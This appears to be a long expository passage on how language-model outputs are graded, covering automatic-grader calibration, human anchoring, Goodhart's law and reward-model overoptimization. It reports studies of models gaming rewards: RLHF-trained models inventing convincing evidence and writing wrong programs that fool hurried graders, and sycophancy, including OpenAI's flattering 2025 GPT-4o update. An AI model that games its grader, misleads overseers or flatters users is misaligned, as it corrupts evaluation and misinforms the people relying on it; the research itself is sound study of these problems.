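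OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of this kind. It covers work tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal memo or building a financial spreadsheet, which took professionals seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the occupation compared work by models and by a human professional without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable styles and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

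OpenAI then built an automatic grader on its GPT-5 model to make the same comparisons. To measure agreement, the researchers gave a full point when two graders made the same choice, half a point when one picked a winner and the other called a tie, and nothing when they picked different winners. The automatic grader's agreement with experts averaged 65.7%, while the experts' agreement with each other averaged 70.8%.

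The five-point gap between the experts and the automatic grader is more significant than it looks, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% on this measure. The experts score at most 21 points above such a grader, and the automatic grader at most 16. These averages also leave out 12 of the 220 tasks, which the automatic grader often couldn't grade or was likely to grade badly.

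The gap also varies by model. The automatic grader agreed less with experts about the work of capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to evidence that language models favour their own output. If OpenAI used this grader to compare one of its models with a competitor's, the errors might not cancel out. The company offers the grader as a cheap substitute for human experts but still recommends using the experts.

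*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) makes a more careful comparison with a human baseline. The study examined whether small language models learn to give harmful advice when training rewards them for pleasing users, and it used GPT-4.1-mini to score how harmful each response was. To check the grader, the three researchers rated 150 responses themselves without seeing the model's scores. They then set aside one person's ratings at a time and compared both those ratings and the automatic scores with the average of the other two people's ratings.

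The automatic grader and the people did about equally well. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.786 for the automatic grader and 0.807 for the people. Spearman's correlation, which measures only how similarly two graders order the responses, was slightly higher for the automatic grader, at 0.831 compared with 0.822. But the automatic grader rated responses in the two advice settings as less harmful on average than the researchers did. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore use its scores to follow changes during training and warn readers not to treat the absolute levels as a measure of safety. They also chose the 150 responses to cover a wide range of automatic scores, which makes the responses easier to order correctly, so the correlations might be lower on a random sample.

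An automatic grader's scores still need correcting even if it matches the human baseline. Arawjo simulated experiments in which two systems were equally good but the grader was biased, and counted how often a standard statistical test on the raw grades found a difference anyway. This should happen 5% of the time. In one simulation with pass-or-fail grades, it happened about 37% of the time, even though the grader's kappa with people was 0.81, which researchers usually describe as "almost perfect" agreement. On rating scales, the problem was often worst when agreement was high, probably because an erratic grader's random errors hide its bias, while a consistent grader's slight bias toward, say, longer answers shows clearly in a large sample. These results come from simulations, and the rate of false findings depends on how much bias Arawjo built in.

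### Seeing the machine's verdict first

All of these calculations rely on the human grades being independent of the automatic ones. Many evaluation tools instead show people the automatic verdict and ask them to fix it if it's wrong, which is quicker. Dietz, in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation*, argues that the result is often "expensive theater". The problem is anchoring, which means that people tend to stay close to the first value they see. Dietz cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024) in which people who saw a system's assessment before giving their own usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. Dietz calls uncritical acceptance of automatic grades the rubber-stamp effect, and expects it to be worse when graders are overworked or short of time.

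Anchoring makes the automatic grader look better in the error table than it is. Suppose the people who graded the 200 answers had seen the automatic grader's verdicts first and caught only half of its mistakes. Five bad answers that it passed would be recorded as good, and five good answers that it failed would be recorded as bad. The table would then show a sensitivity of 95% and a false pass rate of 5%, half the real one. For a model whose answers were good only 20% of the time, the automatic grader would pass 26%, and a correction based on this table would lower that figure to 23%, not 20%. If people had caught none of the mistakes, the table would show a perfect grader and the correction would leave the figure at 26%.

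Many developers also use human grades to improve the automatic grader, by rewording its instructions or giving it graded examples. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes its own criteria and weights them to fit fewer than 100 human grades. If people were anchored by the grader's verdicts when they graded, this tuning teaches the grader to repeat mistakes that people recorded as correct. Its agreement with the reference grades rises, but its accuracy may not. Dietz argues that this contaminates the grader but does not measure the effect. The conclusion still follows directly once people approve verdicts they would otherwise have rejected.

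Even independent grades can't be used for both tuning and calibration. A grader tuned on a set of answers will make fewer mistakes on that set than on new ones, so the error table will again show too few mistakes. Arawjo also counts informal changes as tuning, such as adjusting the prompt after reading through the disagreements. Splitting the human grades before anyone looks at them avoids this problem. For *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers graded 540 outputs for tuning and another 108 for checking the result. The people grading could not see the automatic scores or the names of the models that had written the outputs.

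Dietz acknowledges that people grading independently find it hard to reduce a long answer and a complicated rubric to one number, and that without help they overlook things and interpret the rubric in different ways. Dietz prefers to have experts decide which pieces of information a good answer must contain and let a language model search for them. This makes better use of the experts, but the model can still miss a piece of information or report one that isn't there, so someone has to check a sample of its matches without seeing its verdicts.

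### Outputs unlike the sample

A calibration holds for outputs similar to the ones people graded, and how similar they must be depends on the method. Suppose the developer in the example releases a better model whose answers are good 80% of the time, and the automatic grader's error rates stay the same. The grader will pass 74% of the new answers. The correction formula gives (0.74 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.80, which is right. Prediction-powered inference with the old human grades would add the same two points as before and give 76%. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula because it still works when the share of good answers changes.

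The correction doesn't work when the grader's error rates change. Suppose another model gives good answers 60% of the time, as the original does, but its bad answers are more convincing, so the grader passes 30% of them instead of 10%. The overall pass rate rises to 66%, and correcting it with the old error table gives an estimate of 70% good answers. The model looks ten points better than the original, although people would have judged the same share of its answers good.

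*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' grades with a single error table can make a wrong comparison worse. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points. The automatic grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The gap between its sensitivity and its false pass rate was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. Its raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the correction widened that deficit to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval that ruled out a tie. With a second automatic grader, the correction also made the wrong result worse, giving a deficit of 21.8 points that still looked statistically sound.

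Separate error tables for the two models removed the false confidence, but with Mistral Large the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to be useful. PPI++, with separate human grades for each model, put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of five. No method did well, because the graders were too poor at judging Gemma's answers. The two models also differ in family and size, so successive versions of one model might cause less trouble. A developer can't tell without having people grade some of the new model's outputs, which takes some of the labour the automatic grader was meant to save.

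*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* estimates the automatic grader's error rates from 164 pairs and applies them to 65,704, noting that this assumes the rates are constant. That assumption is reasonable when the small sample comes from the same material as the large one. It is harder to defend when a developer trains a model to score well with the grader, because training changes the kind of output the error rates were measured on.

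## Why training on a grade can change what it measures

In the calibration example, the automatic grader passed 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, and the corrected estimate was that 60% of the model's answers were good. Suppose the developer then trains the model with the same grader, rewarding every answer that passes. After training, the grader passes 82% of the model's new answers.

With the old error rates, the correction gives (0.82 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.90, so the share of good answers seems to have risen from 60% to 90%. But the grader could also pass 820 answers out of 1,000 if the model hadn't improved at all:

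| | Model better, error rates unchanged | Model no better, false pass rate higher |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 900 | 600 |
| Good answers passed | 810 | 540 |
| Bad answers passed | 10 of 100 | 280 of 400 |
| Total passed | 820 | 820 |

In the last column, the false pass rate has risen from 10% to 70%. The answers could even have become worse, since with 50% good answers and a false pass rate of 74%, the grader would still pass 82% of them.

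The pass rate alone doesn't show which of these happened, but having people grade 50 of the passed answers would. They would usually find at most one bad answer if the model had really improved, and about 17 if it hadn't. A developer who relies on the old error table will report 90% in both cases.

### The argument

The case for expecting the false pass rate to rise during training has three premises:

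1. A grade reflects an output's quality plus some error, and part of the error depends on features of the output that the model can change.
2. Training raises the grade by whatever route is easiest.
3. For some outputs, exploiting the error is easier than improving the quality.

If all three premises are true, the grade rises more than the quality does, and a given grade no longer indicates the same quality as before. This is reward hacking, and it doesn't require the model to understand that it is being graded. The premises aren't true of every grader or task, so each premise needs checking.

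### Which errors a model can exploit

If the automatic grader has a 90% chance of passing any good answer and a 10% chance of passing any bad one, whatever else the answer contains, the model can raise its pass rate only by writing more good answers. These random errors slow training, but they average out over many grades.

Suppose a grader passes every bad answer that cites a medical guideline and fails every other bad answer. If one bad answer in ten cites a guideline, the false pass rate is again 10%, and the error table looks the same. But if the model learns to cite a guideline every time, the false pass rate will rise to 100%. The error table records how often the grader is wrong about the model's current outputs, so it is a poor guide to how often the grader could be wrong once training changes those outputs.

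Random error seems fairly harmless in practice. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on comparisons between answers after adding noise that changed about a third of the verdicts. The benefit of extra comparisons followed much the same curve as without the noise, although the fit was a little looser.

Real graders also make errors that a model can exploit. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the text was assertive, and a model can easily learn to write assertively. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists padding, agreeing with the user and making up reasoning as other ways to raise a score, and notes that a model can combine them.

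Exploitable errors do limited damage if they are small for every possible output. If a grade out of 100 is never more than 5 points off, the output with the highest grade can be at most 10 points worse than the best output, because the grader may have overrated the first by 5 points and underrated the second by 5. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of arguments about catastrophic risk, distinguishes this from an error that is merely small on the examples people have tested. Calibration establishes only that the error is small on tested examples, since people grade a sample of what the model currently writes.

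No human grade is accurate enough to rule out reward hacking completely. Skalse and colleagues (2022), cited by Aouad and colleagues, showed that, apart from trivial cases, a reward is impossible to hack only if it ranks all possible models in the same order as true quality does. But training reaches only some of those models, so an imperfect grade can still be useful.

### How training finds the easiest route

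A training algorithm such as GRPO receives only a score for each answer, with no explanation, so a high score makes every feature of that answer more likely, including its facts, tone and length. Over many prompts, the features that most reliably occur with high scores become more common, whether or not they make the answers better.

Training can also reinforce a trick only after the model has produced it, so the tricks a model learns depend on the starting model as well as the grader. A trick that appears in one answer in fifty will turn up quickly during training.

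*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model can write three answers to a prompt. The first two are ordinary answers, with a quality of 0.9 and 0.6, and the model writes each 49% of the time. The third has a quality of 0.4, and the model writes it 2% of the time. The reward gives 60% of its weight to quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature. To complete the example with simple numbers, suppose the third answer has this feature in full and the other two lack it. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest reward.

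Before training, this reward would look perfectly sound. The bad answer is rare, and across the model's outputs the correlation between reward and quality is 0.82. Training with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model then changes the probability of each answer as follows:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and a smaller β, meaning a weaker penalty, makes high rewards count for more. The results for two values of β are:

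| | Share of the worst answer | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Strong penalty (β = 0.1) | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Weak penalty (β = 0.02) | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

With the strong penalty, the model mainly replaces the mediocre answer with the good one and quality improves, but with the weak penalty it comes to give mostly the worst answer. The reward rises under both penalties, and a developer who looked only at the reward would prefer the weak-penalty model. Almost all of that model's outputs are the first and third answers, and the worst answer has the higher reward of the two.

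### Tasks where cheating is hard

Whether a model improves or exploits errors in its grading depends partly on how its work is checked. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026), a study of software built around language models, uses ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in which a program checks exactly whether the task is complete. A model told to put a clean plate in a cupboard can't pass by sounding confident. The study contrasts this kind of check with a learned judge, whose score a model might raise without doing the task.

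*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, in which a legal reasoning model was trained on a reward for surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 scored outputs, that reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero. In the second half of training, the surface reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The model increased the surface features until it reached the limit on how much text it could write. The reward was designed to score those features, so the experiment shows how completely training can separate a score from its purpose, but not how often this happens with better rewards.

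Most work that people grade falls between these extremes. No program can check whether medical advice is good, but some parts of it are easier to verify than others. A grader who looks up a cited guideline will notice if it doesn't exist, so inventing one is less likely to earn a good grade. The model may then cite a real guideline that doesn't apply to the patient, which takes more knowledge to catch.

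### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart argued in a paper on monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people try to use it for control. People now usually quote a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and call it Goodhart's law. That wording is too strong if it means that using a measure as a target always ruins it, because moderate training on the reward improved the answers in the three-answer example.

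*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways the relation between a measure and a goal can break down.

**Regressional** effects arise because anyone who selects for a noisy measure also selects for the noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to theoretical problems about AI systems that act in the world, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be good players, but not as good as their height suggests. When quality and error are independent and follow bell curves, the expected gain in quality is the gain in the grade multiplied by

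$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the two vary equally, an answer that scores 10 points above average is expected to be only 5 points better than average. The grade exaggerates the improvement, but a developer can correct for that. A higher grade still means higher expected quality, so this effect alone would not make the answers worse.

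**Extremal** effects arise when selection leads outside the range in which people observed the relation. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, wind speed increases with height, but this relation changes above a certain layer of the atmosphere. Someone who has measured only below that layer can't tell this from the data. The automatic grader whose false pass rate jumped to 70% has the same problem, because people measured its error rates on answers the model no longer writes.

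In **causal** cases, the measure correlates with the goal for a reason that no longer holds once someone intervenes on the measure. Physicians who cite guidelines may give better advice because they have read the guidelines. Training a model to add citations produces the citations without the reading, so the developer can't use the old correlation to judge the model's answers.

**Adversarial** effects require someone with their own goals who acts on knowledge of the measure. In the standard example, people in colonial India supposedly bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. A model can exploit a grader during ordinary training without having such goals. If it did have them, and understood how people would grade it, past experience with its outputs would be an even poorer guide.

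Whether more training is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, where they call the useless case weak and the harmful case strong. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) relates this tail to the tail of the goal, or how often excellent outputs occur. If excellent outputs are more common than wildly overrated ones, they get most of the highest grades, and training on the grade stays useful. The overrated outputs get the highest grades if they are more common.

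### How the true score rises and falls

The best-known measurements come from an OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Tracking quality throughout training would have required far more human grades than the researchers could afford, so they used a model in place of people. This "gold" grader was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, and the researchers defined its score as the true quality of an answer.

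The gold grader compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then used either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* sampling to raise the scores these smaller models gave. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. As the optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

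The researchers measured how far the outputs had moved from the starting model by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence (the quantity in the training penalty). For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Two formulas fitted the gain in the gold score, *R*:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method and reward model, and β is not the weight of the training penalty. Roughly, α describes the initial gain and β how strongly the gain declines as *d* grows. Differentiating the formulas shows where the gold score peaks. For best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it is at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β*d*.

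For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-*n*, the gain peaks at 1.0 when *d* = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. At *d* = 3, or about 22,000 answers, the gain has fallen to 0.75. The extra searching uses a great deal of computing and makes the selected answer worse.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 well. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training a larger language model did not widen the gap between the two scores, but the researchers tried only two sizes.

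They attributed the decline mostly to extremal effects. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the language model then writes answers far longer than any in the data. They did not expect adversarial effects from models this weak, and warned that the formulas might stop working for more capable ones.

The design also has a weakness, which is that the curves measure agreement with another model, the gold grader, and this is only a rough substitute for human judgement. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, the small reward model picked "A sponge", and the gold grader gave it 0.48. With 30,000 answers, it picked a sentence about potholes, and the gold grader gave this wrong answer a higher score, 0.55. The paper notes that single questions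 are much noisier than averages, but the example shows that the scores used to define true quality can differ from human judgement.

Later researchers have mostly kept this design. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold grader is usually much larger than the reward models because human preferences are too complex for a small model to capture fully. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as Direct Preference Optimization, which have no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Penalising long answers didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse, which suggests that blocking one easy way to raise the score can leave others available.

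### How far to let the model move

If a grade is reliable only near the outputs people have graded, developers can try to keep the model near those outputs. The penalty in the training objective does this, and in the three-answer example it led to a better model. Gao and colleagues found the penalty less helpful. It made the model stop moving sooner but did not raise the gold score at any given distance, so its effect was much like ending training early. They caution that this result could depend on their settings.

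*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that limiting how far training moves a model from its starting point can also fail completely. Suppose a reward model overrates one strange answer by 10,000 points, and the starting model writes that answer once in a million times. A trained model that writes it once in a thousand times gains about 10 points of average reward. Its KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.006, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two answers. The penalty is therefore very small, and 999 answers out of 1,000 are as good or as bad as before.

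This requires the error to have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows. If that probability falls quickly and the error is independent of quality, Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty keeps improving the true quality. They found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two reward models they tested, but they doubt that errors are independent of quality, and Hosking's assertive texts are a reason to share that doubt. A pass-or-fail grade rules out enormous errors, because no answer can score above a pass. But it doesn't prevent the jump in the false pass rate in the calibration example, where each error is small but errors become more common.

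Aouad and colleagues ask how far a model can usefully move when developers have only a certain number of comparisons. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the permitted KL divergence, they find that the attainable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The first limit arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, and the data contain no information about the quality of any others. At best, a developer can pick the best of those 2*M*. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of many draws exceeds the average by an amount that grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. More comparisons therefore justify letting the model move further, but with quickly diminishing returns. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the attainable gain by only about 40%.

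In experiments with a gold grader of 70 billion parameters, the formula fitted the peak gold scores closely, though a plain logarithm often fitted almost as well. The researchers used the gold score to find each peak. A developer without a gold score would have to guess when to stop, or have people grade outputs along the way. The researchers also only selected among existing answers rather than training a language model on the rewards, so training may give different results.

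### What fresh human grades can correct

An error in the reward can come from two places. If *q* is an answer's quality, *h* the grade a person would give it and *r* the reward it receives, then

$$r = q + (h - q) + (r - h)$$

The middle term is the person's error. The last term is the reward model's error, which is the difference between its score and the person's grade. An automatic grader used for training also has both kinds of error if developers calibrated it against people.

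People can correct the reward model's errors by grading new outputs. Suppose a model learns to recommend "a few sips of cooled boiled water" for a constipated baby, and the reward model scores this highly because it was trained only on objections to plain "water". A physician grading the new answer will fail it. Once the developer adds that grade to the data and retrains the reward model, the answer no longer gets a high score.

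Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of RLHF. In each round, a gold grader compared the latest model's answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new reward model and optimised the language model against it. The gap between the reward and the gold score tended to shrink from round to round, especially when they trained the reward model on all the comparisons so far. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and a small gap remained after the fourth.

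Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns of this kind. If a developer covers the same total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, their formula gives an extra gain of β*d* log *k*. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which nobody had tested at the time.

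Fresh grades don't correct the graders' own errors. If graders trust a confident tone too much, they will also overrate the new, more confident answers. Collecting more of their grades may even make things worse, because a reward model that predicts their grades accurately will also learn this bias accurately. The check on 50 passed answers fails in the same way. If the physicians give an irrelevant guideline as much credit as the automatic grader does, they will pass nearly all 50, and the developer will conclude that 90% of the model's answers are good. Only evidence from outside the grades, such as patient outcomes, would reveal the mistake.

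Even careful grades can miss what matters to users. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the method relies on people in a controlled setting wanting the same things as the system's later users. For instance, a physician who grades a single answer for accuracy may not notice that a worried parent couldn't follow it.

None of this appears in the experiments with gold graders, because the gold score is correct by definition, so *h* − *q* is always zero. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They mention a simulated robot hand, trained on people's choices between video clips, that learned to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. People making new choices from the same camera angle would have rewarded it again.

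## What happened when models were trained on human approval

The experiments with gold graders can't show whether people become worse at judging a model once it was trained on their approval. To find out, researchers have to show human graders the model's outputs from before and after training, on tasks where the researchers know the right answers.

Such a test can support three separate claims: people approve more of the model's outputs even though no more of them are correct, they make more mistakes when judging the outputs, and they become more confident in their mistakes.

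Approval can rise while correctness stays the same, even if graders make fewer mistakes. Suppose 50 of a model's 100 answers are correct, and graders approve 30 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones. After training, 50 answers are still correct, but graders now approve 45 of those and still approve 10 of the wrong ones. Approval has risen from 40% to 55%, and the graders' mistakes have fallen from 30 to 15. This could happen if the model learned to explain its correct answers more clearly, so a study has to measure the graders' mistakes as well as their approval.

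### Reading questions and programs

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined all three claims on two tasks. In the reading task, a small language model picked one of two answers to a question about a story and wrote an argument for it. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and three to five people with no time limit had settled which answer was correct. In the programming task, another small model wrote a Python program. Each problem had about 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

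The graders had much less time. The team hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question, with the story in front of them. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. For each task, the graders judged outputs for 250 questions from the model before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them.

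The team trained the models on automatic rewards that imitate human judgement. For the reading task, one reward model learned from people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question, and another learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. The correlation between this reward and the graders' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between graders (0.63).

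| Task and training reward | Approval | Error rate | False pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | up 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | up 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The error rate counts both wrong outputs that graders accepted and correct outputs that they rejected. The false pass rate here covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The increases of 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming reported in the paper's abstract are percentage-point rises in the false pass rate. The error rate rose by 15.6 points for reading and 14.4 points for programming.

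Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs, so the data support the first two claims. In one reading run, graders were wrong about 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than chance. The students who graded programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of graders, depending on the run, so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people.

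The evidence that graders became more confident is weaker. Graders stated how likely an output was to be correct, in steps of 25 percentage points. After the models' training, graders accepted more wrong reading answers with 100% confidence, but for programs the increase was mostly at 75%. Wen and colleagues call these results preliminary and warn that the pay scheme discouraged graders from saying they were unsure. A grader who claimed certainty about a program earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, while "unsure" paid $2. Someone guessing at random would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, so the stated confidence can't be taken as a probability.

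After training on human approval, the reading model invented quotations and statistics that graders found convincing. The earlier version also invented evidence, but it was often irrelevant, and one of its arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. In the programming task, one wrong program passed all four tests that a grader wrote for it, and the grader was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so graders had to rely more on their tests.

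In the programming experiment, training rewarded programs for passing easy tests. Graders in a hurry also write easy tests, so the model could fool them without having learned anything about people. Either way, the graders end up approving wrong programs. In a further run, the team rewarded the models only for correct outputs. Correctness improved and the false pass rate rose much less, so the imperfect reward seems to have caused most of the damage.

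### The missing stories

The reading results have a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the experiment's code and found that the model gave the same letter, "A" or "B", about 98% of the time. They traced this to the code cutting off each story after a few hundred tokens, less than a tenth of the average story's length.

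Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories. It judged that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the shortened text. They checked only that GPT-4o could answer the questions from the full stories, which it did more than 90% of the time. But so much of the text was cut that most questions would be unanswerable even if the estimate were far off.

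The reward models scored each argument without access to the story, using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument. When a model usually can't know the answer and its reward doesn't depend on the story, training rewards little except sounding convincing. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention either problem. That is slightly unfair, because a table in the original appendix lists one reward model's inputs, which don't include the story, but few readers would have noticed.

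In a corrected run, Chandna and colleagues gave both the language model and the reward model the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had it reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

This failed replication covers only one of the study's three runs, the reading task with the reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. It had no human graders, so it shows that the model became more accurate, but not whether people's false pass rate rose or fell.

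Chandna and colleagues then put the cuts back and hid the story from the reward model again, while keeping the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell, and they concluded that the reward hacking had disappeared. That conflicts with their claim that the missing stories fully explained it, because the stories were still missing in this run. Either the newer model or the new prompts must have made a difference, and they didn't have the computing budget to find out which.

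The conclusion also depends on a narrow definition of reward hacking, which requires accuracy to fall while the reward rises. If the reward rose in this run as it did in the others, the model still scored higher with the reward model without becoming much more accurate. The original study made the same claim about approval from human graders.

Wen and colleagues replied in a version of the critique posted on the LessWrong forum in December 2025. They said they had intended the reward models to be flawed, because real graders with limited time can't check a long text either. They also said that training software commonly cuts long inputs short, and that they had never prompted or directly rewarded the models to deceive people. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended.

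The reply is reasonable if the experiment was meant to show what happens under very weak supervision. But the paper presented the setup as standard practice, and its graders could see the story, while the reward model trained to imitate them could not. The reading results therefore provide little evidence about RLHF in which the reward model can check an answer against its source.

The programming result is less doubtful. The training code cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The critics didn't retrain that model, though, and they doubt that the cuts explain most of the effect. The result comes from ten student graders, a small model and a reward based on two easy tests. It shows that training a model on a hurried person's checks can make those checks less reliable, but not how often this happens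 in commercial training.

### When agreement earns the reward

In both of these tasks, the graders had no personal interest in the answer. People who talk to a chatbot often do, and they may like an answer because it agrees with them. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to endorse a user's belief even when the belief is false, and some also use it for flattery. The best-known study is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma and colleagues. According to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), graders in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and optimising against reward models sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement.

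A small preference for agreement in the grades doesn't by itself show how much a trained model will agree. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes it worse. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let *p* be the share of the starting model's answers that endorse it. With a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, training changes that share by approximately

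$$\Delta p \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

β is the weight of the penalty, as in the earlier formulas, and the bracket is the average reward for answers that endorse the belief minus the average reward for answers that correct it. (Shapira and colleagues write the formula with the inverse of this β.) If answers that endorse the belief get a higher average reward, sycophancy increases.

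If the starting model endorses the false belief 20% of the time and β is 1, a reward 0.5 higher for agreeing answers raises that share by about 8 points, to 28%. From a starting share of 1%, the same reward gap adds about half a point. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a starting model is largely protected from this effect if it gives the correct facts with high probability, whatever the user believes.

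That protection weakens as the penalty does. If β is 0.1 and every agreeing answer has a reward 0.5 higher than every correcting one, the exact formula raises the share of agreeing answers from 1% to about 60%. A weak penalty can also increase sycophancy when correcting answers have higher rewards on average, provided a few agreeing answers have extremely high rewards. Tests on a lightly trained model may therefore not detect sycophancy that appears when the developer trains it harder.

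Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tested. They propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop sycophancy from increasing. This changes the rest of the training as little as possible, but the developer needs a reliable way to detect when an answer agrees with a false belief.

### The GPT-4o update

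OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made a model more sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, changed how the model used memory, and added newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

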